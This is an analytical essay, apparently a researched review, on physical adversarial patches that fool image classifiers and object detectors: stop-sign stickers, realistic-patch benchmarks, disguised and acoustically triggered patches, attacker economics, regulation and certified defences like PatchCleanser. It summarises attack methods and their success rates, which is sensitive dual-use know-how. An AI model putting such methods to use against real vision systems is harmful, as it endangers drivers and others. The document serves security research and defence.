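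They tested each design from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer and had classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions. They used two classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones.

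| Change to the sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a whole stop sign, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | no figure |
| Stop sign with black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with similar stickers, made for this classifier | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
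| Poster over a right-turn sign, with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.33% | no figure |

The stop sign stickers are much better evidence than a photograph of a table because they were on a real, full-sized sign and kept working as the camera moved. All five failures of the graffiti stickers came at ten feet or less, when a car has nearly reached the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues trained both of the classifiers they attacked, and one of them, LISA-CNN, knew only 17 types of sign. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), it was trained on about 4,500 signs, and the classifiers in autonomous cars would probably be more robust. A classifier also needs a picture of the sign alone, and the researchers cropped every picture by hand to match those they had used to design the stickers. When they later cropped more loosely,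 the rate at which the abstract stickers produced the chosen answer fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, which may be all that an attacker needs.

The attack also required the model's weights. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and that defenders should prepare for the strongest attacker anyway, but they left black-box attacks as an open question. *IEEE Spectrum* wrongly described white-box access as the ability to show signs to a car and see what it recognizes. Any owner can do that, but it is query access, which Eykholt and colleagues did not test.

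### Which rules a patch keeps

The patch fits best among content-preserving perturbations, one of the five classes of attacker that Gilmer and colleagues describe. The attacker must work with an existing scene and keep its content recognizable to people, such as the banana on the table or the word STOP on the sign, but does not have to hide the change. The patch is still small in $L_0$, the number of changed pixels. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the RP2 signs were "far from subtle" and would follow the standard rules only if one counted them as small in $L_0$.

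They treat physical limits, such as those of a printer, separately from these classes. RP2 explicitly accounts for such limits. A patch that exists only in an image file is allowed to be visible but isn't limited by what a printer can reproduce or a camera can capture, so it is a poor model of a person with a sticker.

The two excuses for visibility also lead to different threat models. If nobody is watching the camera, the attacker can use any input, which is Gilmer and colleagues' unconstrained class. A patch's success would then depend only on the model, but a patch would be just one option among many. If people are present, the input has to look ordinary to them, and a garish square may not, even when it fools the model. Graffiti is the most persuasive case because people often see it on signs and, as Eykholt and colleagues put it, it can "hide in the human psyche". They gave this as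 the reason for their design but did not test it on passers-by.

### Putting the patch on real signs

Many patch papers, such as *DPatch*, claim physical relevance but test the patch by pasting it into image files. According to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), DPatch's 40-by-40-pixel patch cut a detector's accuracy score from 65.70% to zero, but only digitally. The same paper warns that gains in digital tests can collapse in physical ones. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that LaVAN, another early patch attack, assumed white-box access and worked only in the digital domain.

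Researchers have a practical reason for testing patches digitally. Hingun and colleagues point out that printing and photographing patches is slow and expensive, so the samples are too small for statistical conclusions, and different groups use different printers, distances and lighting. Digital tests can be large, but they commonly put a square patch, facing the camera, anywhere in the picture and ignore the lighting. Hingun and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both by taking 14,651 road signs from real street photographs, working out how each sign was tilted and lit, and drawing the patch onto it accordingly. To choose the drawing method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch and compared the results.

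They then compared this benchmark with the usual digital test, in which software pastes one clean picture of a sign, slightly rotated, at random places in street photographs. The attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch design for each type of sign. The table gives the share of signs that three undefended detectors found without the patch but missed or misnamed with it. Each cell lists the result from the usual digital test first and the realistic one second.

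| Patches on each sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

About half of the apparent success disappears with the smallest patch. Lighting explains a good part of the gap, since leaving it out raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed, and that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended model on less than 28% of signs. Their table doesn't quite support that figure, because even the smallest patch had a success rate of 28% to 39% in this version of the test, which sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. In the main version,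 which has 100 types of sign, the same patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points.

The bottom row matters more for the argument because it shows that two large patches still defeated every undefended detector on more than four signs in five. Hingun and colleagues say this is close to the size that Eykholt's group and others had used. The early success on stop signs was therefore probably not a fluke, but it depended on covering a lot of the sign. Hingun and colleagues think that even a 10-by-10-inch patch is likely to draw attention. Like the graffiti argument, this is a guess about how people would react.

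The benchmark by Hingun and colleagues doesn't settle how well a determined attacker could do. The patches were digital and never printed. The attacker had only five photographs of each type of sign in the main version and 50 in the simpler one, and Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that more might help. But the attacker also had the model's weights, and the rates would most likely fall without them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, published eight years after RP2, still gives its attacker complete knowledge of one detector and expects the patch to work on others.

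This evidence supports the argument's claim about the access physical attackers have. It also supports the claim about changing viewpoints, but only if the attacker has the model's weights and the patch is large enough. It does not support the claim that an attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier.

### Making the patch look ordinary

Larger patches work better but are easier to notice, so researchers have tried to disguise them. *DisPatch* (2025) traces this work for patches that hide people from detectors. The first printable ones were easy to notice. Later researchers restricted the optimizer to camouflage patterns, or made patches that show animals using generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) guides an image generator with a text description, so that the patch on a long-sleeved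 T-shirt comes out green for a forest or sandy for a desert. *Vision transformers* (2025) adds the creases that clothing forms when worn. It tested the patches on four vision transformers, a newer kind of network, which classified whether a picture showed a person. The attack's success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, depending on the model.

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks. Of the 20 papers that claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, 11 had no experiment to support the claim. Li and colleagues then used a driving simulator to produce 2,688 pictures of cars, some plain, some with ordinary decorative paint and some with one of five published attack patterns. They asked 126 people to rate how natural the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged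 3.93. The most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77, and it wasn't one of the two that their designers had claimed were more natural than the rest.

Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to about 35%, and patterns looked more natural from farther away. The raters were young people from a university campus who were asked to judge each picture and saw it for two and a half seconds. A driver has less time and hasn't been asked to judge anything. A low rating also doesn't show whether anyone would remove or report the pattern, which is what an attacker would care about. The study does show that researchers' own impressions of stealth are unreliable.

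Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Seeing Isn't Believing* to have solved several of these problems at once. They train a generator to turn an ordinary image into a patch meant to make a model predict a chosen wrong class, while keeping it close to the original. They describe the method as realistic, targeted and black-box, and report success rates above 99%. They counted a patch as realistic if at least eight out of ten people thought it blended into the scene.

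Those success rates depend heavily on where the patch goes. For each photograph, the program uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the network's answer and puts the patch there. On ResNet-50, a patch covering 2% of the picture succeeded 97.75% of the time in the chosen spot, 4.75% in the centre and 4.98% at random positions. The gap was narrower in some cases with larger patches or other networks, but on German traffic signs the small patch never succeeded more than 14% of the time at random positions, compared with at least 89% in the chosen ones. An attacker can choose where to put a sticker on a sign, but it is harder to see a moving camera's frame and then make the sticker appear at a chosen point in it.

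The black-box label is doubtful too. Training works by raising the victim model's probability for the chosen class, which an outsider ordinarily can't see, and the stand-in network that chooses where the patch goes is a ResNet-50, the same design as one of the victim models. Kazoom and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally and left printing them to future work.

Instead of running an optimizer, other researchers ask a text-to-image model for something like a blue square stop sign, which lacks the features that people use to recognize one, and keep the pictures that a detector still reports as a stop sign. *AngleRoCL* (2025) describes this as a black-box attack that works in the physical world, since writing a prompt requires no access to the detector. It is an appearing attack, and probably the closest to what Brown and colleagues promised.

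In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how well such pictures work within a scene. They ran YOLOv5, a common detector, on patches released by the inventors of the method, placing them against a black background and in street photographs. The detector reported a stop sign for about 37% of the patches on black and for 12% to 17% in the three street scenes. One patch produced a confident detection in one scene and none in another. Results for small patches also depended on their position, while those for large patches were more consistent. Some of the test positions were unrealistic, with patches hanging in the sky.

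*MAGIC* addresses this with three cooperating programs built on a large language model. The first writes the prompt for the image generator, and the second uses a photograph of the scene to choose a plausible place and size for the patch. The third checks whether the patch fools the detector and looks natural, and sends it back for another round if it fails either check. Naturalness is judged by a language model instructed to act as a human observer, which is a weak substitute for asking people, given how badly the designers in Li and colleagues' survey judged their own work.

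Making patches blend in also weakens the original argument, because it requires knowledge of the surroundings that the attacker was supposed to do without. Xing and colleagues need a photograph of the place and repeated outputs from the target detector, and their patch is made for that place. The forest and desert patterns have the same limitation to a lesser degree. Brown and colleagues' attacker could download a sticker and use it anywhere without knowing the scene, but relied on people ignoring a bright swirl on the table.

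Not all of the newest designs blend in. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) matches its patches to clothing textures but still lists their appearance as a limitation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes local patches as too conspicuous and restyles the entire vehicle instead. The attacker then has to repaint a car, which is much more work than putting up a sticker.

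## The argument that real attackers would choose something simpler

Gilmer and colleagues asked how likely a motivated attacker would be to choose an adversarial example over an attack with no machine-learning component. Putting up a sticker takes less work than repainting a car, but an attacker has to design the sticker first, which isn't necessary for knocking over a road sign. The researchers argued that if an easier route to the same goal doesn't require the model to mislabel anything, the research has probably missed something important about that system's security.

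### The stop sign, the guard and the licence plate

In Gilmer and colleagues' main example, the attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. The stickers that Eykholt's group designed could cause this, but they took a lot of effort and expertise, and stickers designed for one model may not work on the model in a real car. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every model, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Stop signs already fall down, and Gilmer and colleagues included an ordinary photograph of a fallen one.

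They added that a safe car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Even the best detectors miss some undamaged signs. Designers must therefore build control systems that stay safe when sign detection fails. If a car handles a missing sign safely, a patch that hides the sign achieves little, and if it doesn't, the attacker can cover the sign with a bag instead.

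The argument is weaker against an appearing attack, which makes a vision system detect an object that isn't there, because knocking down a real stop sign can't make a car detect a new one. The attacker could instead put up a copy of a real sign, but that would also fool human drivers. A patch could make the car detect a stop sign where human drivers don't see one.

In the checkpoint example, an impostor has to get past a guard as well as a face-recognition system. Researchers had designed patterned eyeglasses that made a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for somebody else, and had suggested that an impostor might use them to enter a restricted area. Gilmer and colleagues thought an impostor would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could also fool the guard. Because face recognition makes mistakes, the guard may have instructions to compare the visitor with the picture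 the system returns. If the guard never does this, the impostor only has to avoid looking suspicious and can choose from many disguises. Gilmer and colleagues didn't estimate costs, though, and a convincing prosthetic face probably costs much more than printed glasses.

They made similar points about traffic cameras and cheques. A licence plate that makes the software read the wrong number may only lead to a human review, so a driver would do better with something that also defeats the reviewer, such as fake mud, a retractable cover or a clear spray sold to overexpose photographs of the plate. If a cheque is altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, the fraud fails once a teller looks at the image, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive.

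Gilmer and colleagues did not test any of these arguments about what a sensible attacker would do. They described their own attack scenarios as sketches that don't reflect a complete understanding of each threat.

### RAND's study of military attackers

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, examined the question for the US Department of Defense. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a scenario in which American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar, and equipment that intercepts communications. Software examines the data because people can review only a small part of it. Another program combines the detections, and a person checks what the software reports. The enemy wants the asset to go unreported. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy has to change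 physical objects or signals, because an enemy who had broken into the American network could do something more destructive than alter a few pixels.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an attacker would need to know. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attack built with the model's weights reduced this to 8%. An attacker without the training data or the right network design, who trained a surrogate on other pictures, still reduced it to 18%. That result is hard to reconcile with one of the study's main conclusions, that such attacks are hard to carry out partly because they require so much knowledge. However, it is weak evidence about patches, because the attack changed every pixel digitally. They also suspected that their surrogate closely resembled the target because the pictures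 in CIFAR-10 are so alike.

To test the patches outdoors, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep on some runs and laid them along its route on others. They then ran the film through three detectors, having designed the patches with complete knowledge of these models. Pasting the patches into images digitally reduced detection to nearly zero. The printed patches could still confuse the detectors at about 100 feet, where the software reported the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

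Zhang and colleagues gave no success rate for the printed patches, and the detectors were poorly suited to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert conditions, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Even so, the comparison shows how misleading the digital result alone would have been.

From this test, they estimated that an enemy facing real surveillance aircraft might need patches the size of football fields, which would be too large for moving vehicles. The estimate was for an aircraft at 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometres away, while the drone in their test was 0.4 kilometres away. It is rough because such an aircraft would presumably carry a much longer lens than the drone, which would make the patch look larger along with the vehicle.

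They also calculated that a patch which worked in 99% of frames would not be enough. Video has 30 frames per second, so a detector that succeeds in one frame out of 100 finds the vehicle once every

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds},$$

which they considered enough for tracking software to follow it. The calculation treats errors in different frames as independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so failures probably come in runs, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

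Zhang and colleagues simulated the radar test by adding the bright reflection of a one-foot metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, fell from 57% to 32%, but rose to 56% after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. They also pointed out that a transmitter might put false information into a radar image and deceive both the software and the analysts. As in the checkpoint example, an enemy who could do that would have no reason to settle for noise that fools only the software.

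Zhang and colleagues' audio test was the only one that compared an optimized attack directly with simpler alternatives. A program identified which of 100 people was speaking, and was right 82% of the time on average. An optimized change to the recording, hardly audible to people, reduced this to 70%. Adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%, lowering the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second) reduced it to 32%, and making the recording quieter reduced it to 75%. The comparison is biased toward the simple methods because the optimized attack was designed against speech transcription, a different task. The optimized attack was also much harder to detect than the others.

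They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that cheaper, more practical and more effective methods often exist. For cameras, they showed only the first of these. The Jeep test shows that patches are hard to use against aircraft, but it didn't compare them with a camouflage net over the Jeep.

The study also left out decoys because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. An enemy could use decoys to overwhelm the people checking the system's detections with false ones. A patch might suit this purpose better, since it has to produce only one convincing detection and can lie on the ground in one place.

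### Evidence from companies

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* extends the economic argument beyond vision. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Meta, Norton and other companies, start from the principle that any attacker with enough resources will eventually succeed. A defence can only make an attack take more work or make failure worse for the attacker. The attacker then uses the easiest method that works, and the defender prioritises the most likely threats.

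Apruzzese and colleagues supported this argument with cases from industry, including one from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. According to the slides for their 2023 conference talk, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

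This is useful evidence because the attackers were real and had money at stake. However, the sample included only cases the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page optimized well enough for the detector to accept it confidently. The sample shows that crude methods are common, but it can't show how often sophisticated ones succeed.

In another case, a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which would miss this difference in time. In a review of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three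 gave a cost in money, and none counted the cost of people's time.

Facebook has described a spam filter with several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk attempts, so few posts reach the deep-learning models at the end. Spammers have to get past every layer, and the system delays its response, which makes it harder for them to learn from each attempt. A printed pattern that fooled one model in such a system might still be stopped by another layer.

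Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that came from adversarial examples. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than their paper's title. None of their case studies involves a camera or a printed object, and someone standing in front of a camera can't produce thousands of variations as easily as a phisher or spammer can.

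*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the argument that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the most practical attack. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the point about real attackers and reports no new incidents.

Surveys of people who build these systems also support this argument, though much of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues summarize several of them. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020 and found that most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning and were mainly worried about poisoning (tampering with the training data). Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, and the general response was "Why do so?"

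*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes the same mismatch. Most research deals with evasion attacks, which include patches, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. It also cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned. Companies may therefore give patches a low priority either after weighing the risk or without ever considering it. The surveys can't distinguish these cases, and they cover machine learning in general rather than cameras.

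### When a patch is worth its cost

The economic argument does not rule out patches. It says that an attacker will use one only when it beats the alternatives, and a simple formula shows when that could happen. For each method $m$, the attacker's expected gain is

$$U(m) = p(m)\,V - c(m) - d(m)\,F$$

Here $V$ is the value of the goal to the attacker, $p(m)$ is the chance that method $m$ achieves it, $c(m)$ is the money and time the method takes, $d(m)$ is the chance of getting caught, and $F$ is the attacker's loss if caught.

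Suppose an attacker's goal is worth 1,000 (all the numbers here are invented). Knocking over a sign works 90% of the time, costs 10 and carries a 20% chance of getting caught. A patch works 40% of the time, costs 150 and carries a 2% chance of getting caught. If the penalty for getting caught is 2,000, knocking over the sign has an expected gain of 490 and the patch 210. If the penalty is 5,000, knocking over the sign has an expected loss of 110 and the patch an expected gain of 150, so the patch is the better choice even though it fails 60% of the time.

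Critics of patch research mostly compare $p$ and $c$, where the simple method nearly always does better. The best reply concerns $d$. Drivers will notice a fallen stop sign and someone will report it, but they can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so it may stay in place for weeks while it misleads vision systems. This reply assumes that people ignore the stickers, and the ratings collected by Li's group give some reason to doubt that.

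Rules can also prevent simpler attacks. In a scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, guards watching for a banned group make sure that everyone's face is visible, so a mask would fail immediately. Covering a licence plate would also fail if the police stopped the car. In such cases, hiding the object is suspicious or illegal, while an unusual pattern may not be. Stickers on a road sign are a weaker example, since defacing the sign is likely to be an offence too.

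Sharing patches could also lower their cost, because one expert would pay for the design and everyone else would pay only for the printing. But a shared pattern is easier to recognize. In a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with "no obvious watermarks", not the optimization. Zhang and colleagues expected an attack to stop working soon after defenders noticed it, so an attacker who wants to reuse a pattern has a strong reason to keep it secret.

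### A patch that affects only one car

A patch by the road normally affects every car whose vision model is vulnerable to it. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to harm one person, and it makes discovery more likely, because a test car may pass the patch first. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this in *TPatch* with a patch that stays harmless until the attacker sends a signal to a particular car's camera.

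The signal is sound, too high for people to hear. Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and sound at certain frequencies makes those sensors report movement that isn't happening. The camera corrects for the false movement and so blurs the image. Zhu and colleagues optimized the patch to fool the model only when the picture has this kind of blur:

$$\min_p\; \underset{x,\,l,\,t}{\mathbb{E}}\left[L_{pos} + \lambda L_{neg}\right] + \alpha L_{TV} + \beta L_{content}$$

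As before, $p$ is the patch, and the average runs over images, positions and transformations. $L_{pos}$ is small when the patch fools the model in the blurred image, and $L_{neg}$ is small when the model behaves normally without that blur. $L_{TV}$ discourages abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which helps the pattern survive printing and filming. $L_{content}$ keeps the patch similar to a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character. The weights $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of these terms.

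In digital tests on three detectors, the patch hid an object 88.4% of the time and created a false one 91.9% of the time. An attempt counted as a success only if the patch worked with the blur and changed nothing without it.

Zhu and colleagues then printed the patches and drove a small autonomous vehicle towards them on closed roads, using a smartphone on the front as its camera. They measured the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each video, out of about 300 at the slowest speed. On the detector each patch was made for, the average success rate in that run was 100% for hiding a stop sign and 86.4% for making the detector report one that wasn't there. On other detectors, the rates were 98.3% and 64.2%. The blur alone, with no patch on the sign, hid it in 3.3% of frames. Ordinary driving without the signal rarely set off the patch, with average rates of 0.6% for hiding a sign and 1.1%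 for creating one in the speed tests.

These results show that a patch can be selective, but they come from favourable conditions. Reporting only the best stretch of each video raises the numbers, and the vehicle never went faster than 15 kilometres per hour. The detectors analysed recorded video on a server, so no car braked or failed to stop because of the patch. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model and not the whole vehicle.

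The signal also requires a camera of the same model as the target's, so that the attacker can study its sensors, and a detection model similar to the car's. Zhu and colleagues tried placing the sound source beside the road, in a following car and on the target vehicle. The roadside version worked at up to about 6 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 0.43 seconds, or about 13 frames of video, far fewer than the 150 in their main measure. The following car had to stay about a metre behind the target. Putting the source on the target requires someone to leave a device near the camera, perhaps during maintenance, and a person with that much access to a car probably has simpler ways to sabotage it.

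TPatch therefore addresses the objection that patches affect everyone, but it makes the attack considerably harder to carry out. It makes most sense for an attacker who wants to target one particular victim, can get close, and needs the patch to look harmless before and after the attack.

### Five attackers compared

The table applies the comparison to five kinds of attacker. The goals are simplified, and the last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

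| Attacker | Goal | Simplest means (judgement) | What a patch adds (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road saboteur | Make automated cars miss a stop sign or stop for a false one | Knock over or bag the sign, or put up a copy of a real one | Human drivers may notice nothing. With a trigger, the attacker could pick out one car at close range |
| Checkpoint impostor | Pass as an authorized person | A good disguise, which also fools a guard | Possibly a lower price, but only where no person compares faces |
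| Person avoiding surveillance | Stop cameras from detecting or identifying them | A mask, a hat or another route | An uncovered face and fairly ordinary clothes, where covering up would attract attention |
| Shoplifter | Take goods without an alert from the shop's cameras | Keep the goods out of the cameras' view | Very little where staff are watching, and perhaps more in a shop that relies on cameras alone |
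| Military force | Keep equipment from being found from the air | Netting, natural cover or ordinary decoys | Little for moving vehicles, on RAND's evidence. Decoys remain untested there |

People avoiding surveillance have the best reason to consider a patch. Simpler methods, such as masks, can be conspicuous or forbidden, the software they want to fool may run without anyone checking it, and companies already sell clothing for the purpose. But the wearer would have trouble finding out whether the clothing works. Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine-learning system "invisible" if its output never directly reaches the people it affects, or reaches them only after a long delay. While a mask wearer knows that the face is covered, someone who walks past a camera in a patterned jumper would not find out whether the software had detected them unless a guard turned up.

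## The argument for defending against patches before attacks are common

Manufacturers have to decide how to protect a product before they know which methods attackers will prefer. If knocking over a sign is easier than designing a sticker, sticker attacks may stay rare. But a company that wrongly counts on this could have thousands of vulnerable cameras in use by the time it finds out. According to the precautionary view, an attack can be worth defending against before it has victims if it is cheap and hard to notice, and if the vulnerability would be slow to fix in products already in use.

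Several surveys take this view of patches. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* argues that patches are attractive to attackers with modest resources because a printed sticker is enough. Wei and colleagues consider defences crucial because cameras now do safety-critical work in face recognition, driving and surveillance. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, want engineers to know which defence works against which attack as companies put vision models into vehicles and hospitals. These are reasons to think a successful attack would matter, but they are not estimates of how likely one is.

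A reactive defender waits for an attack, studies it and then changes the system, as companies do when they update a spam filter. A proactive defender works out what an attacker might do, tries it on the system and fixes the weaknesses before release. Reactive defence works well when attacks leave evidence and a fix reaches every copy of the product quickly. If a patch makes a camera miss a sign, however, the driver may never learn why, and the manufacturer has to obtain the pattern, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update.

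The manufacturer also has to notice the attack. NIST calls detection an ongoing challenge and cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which is itself very hard. It advises designing protections before deploying AI in critical domains.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of the fix. Let $q$ be the chance that attacks begin during the product's lifetime, $H$ the harm they would do per week, $T$ the number of weeks until a fix reaches users, and $s$ the share of the harm that an early defence would prevent. If $C$ is the cost of that defence, including any new errors it introduces, then it is worth having when

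$$C < q\,s\,H\,T$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $q$ is 2%, $s$ is 60%, $H$ is 1,000,000 and $C$ is 100,000. If a fix takes one week, early defence saves 12,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If a fix takes 50 weeks, early defence saves 600,000 on average, which is clearly worth the cost. The least certain of these values is $q$, because there are few recorded attacks from which to estimate it.

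### What the official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy has a short passage on "physically realizable attacks". Its examples are adversarial eyeglasses, the road-sign stickers from Eykholt's group, and ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors. The passage covers patches without using the term. In its voluntary guidelines on evaluation, NIST asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but doesn't ask them to test it with printed attacks or a camera.

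*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A patch clearly fits this description, but the article doesn't name patches or prescribe a physical test. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the standards and benchmarks that would address them.

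These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by section A of the Act's first annex. Cars are in section B, and the Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle law. Article 15 will therefore apply directly to some face-recognition cameras, but not to the self-driving cars that most patch papers use as their example.

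The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life and to test their protections before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The example threats in its annex mostly concern servers, communication links, software updates and stored data. The version that took effect in 2021 doesn't mention adversarial examples or patches, or prescribe a test with altered road signs. But manufacturers must also consider relevant risks beyond the examples, so a company that judged patches to be a serious risk would have to deal with them. The company makes that judgement itself, subject to the approval authority's checks.

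### How a certified defence works

A legal duty to resist adversarial examples is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a defence works. Most defences are tested against known attacks, and stronger attacks have often overturned the results. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a training method called defensive distillation cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack later defeated it, and that another group got past 13 more published defences.

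A certified patch defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern or position, can change the model's answer for a given image. The guarantee also holds against future attacks within those limits, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) presents as an advantage of the approach.

*PatchCleanser*, one of the best-known defenses, works with any image classifier by covering parts of the picture. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Their pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, and they assumed a single patch of 20 by 20 pixels, or 2.4% of the picture. They used 36 black squares, called masks, each 38 pixels wide, at positions 19 pixels apart in a six-by-six grid. With this spacing, at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

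The program then does the following:

1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, covers each with a different mask and classifies them all. If the 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and tries it again together with every mask in the set. If all of these pictures give the same minority answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

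To find out whether a clean picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ is safe, the defender tests it with every pair of masks in advance. The classifier $f$ has to be right every time:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } 1 \le i \le j \le 36$$

The symbol $\odot$ means applying the mask to the picture by blacking out the pixels under the mask. The 36 masks form $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

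Suppose a picture passes, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, say $m_7$, covers the patch completely. With $m_7$ applied, alone or with a second mask, the picture looks exactly as it would have without the patch, so the classifier gives the correct answer. If all 36 answers agree in step 1, they must therefore be correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because pairing its mask with $m_7$ produces the correct answer and breaks the agreement. If the correct answer is in the minority, $m_7$ passes step 2 and the program returns that answer. If it is in the majority, step 3 returns it. The program therefore returns the correct answer even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence.

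The proof applies only to pictures that pass, and only 4.8% of road signs did when Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier normally, because a mask over the middle of a sign can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. They then trained the classifier on pictures covered with pairs of the same masks, placed more often over the centre, so that it learned to use whatever remained visible. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 test pictures.

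| Measure | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
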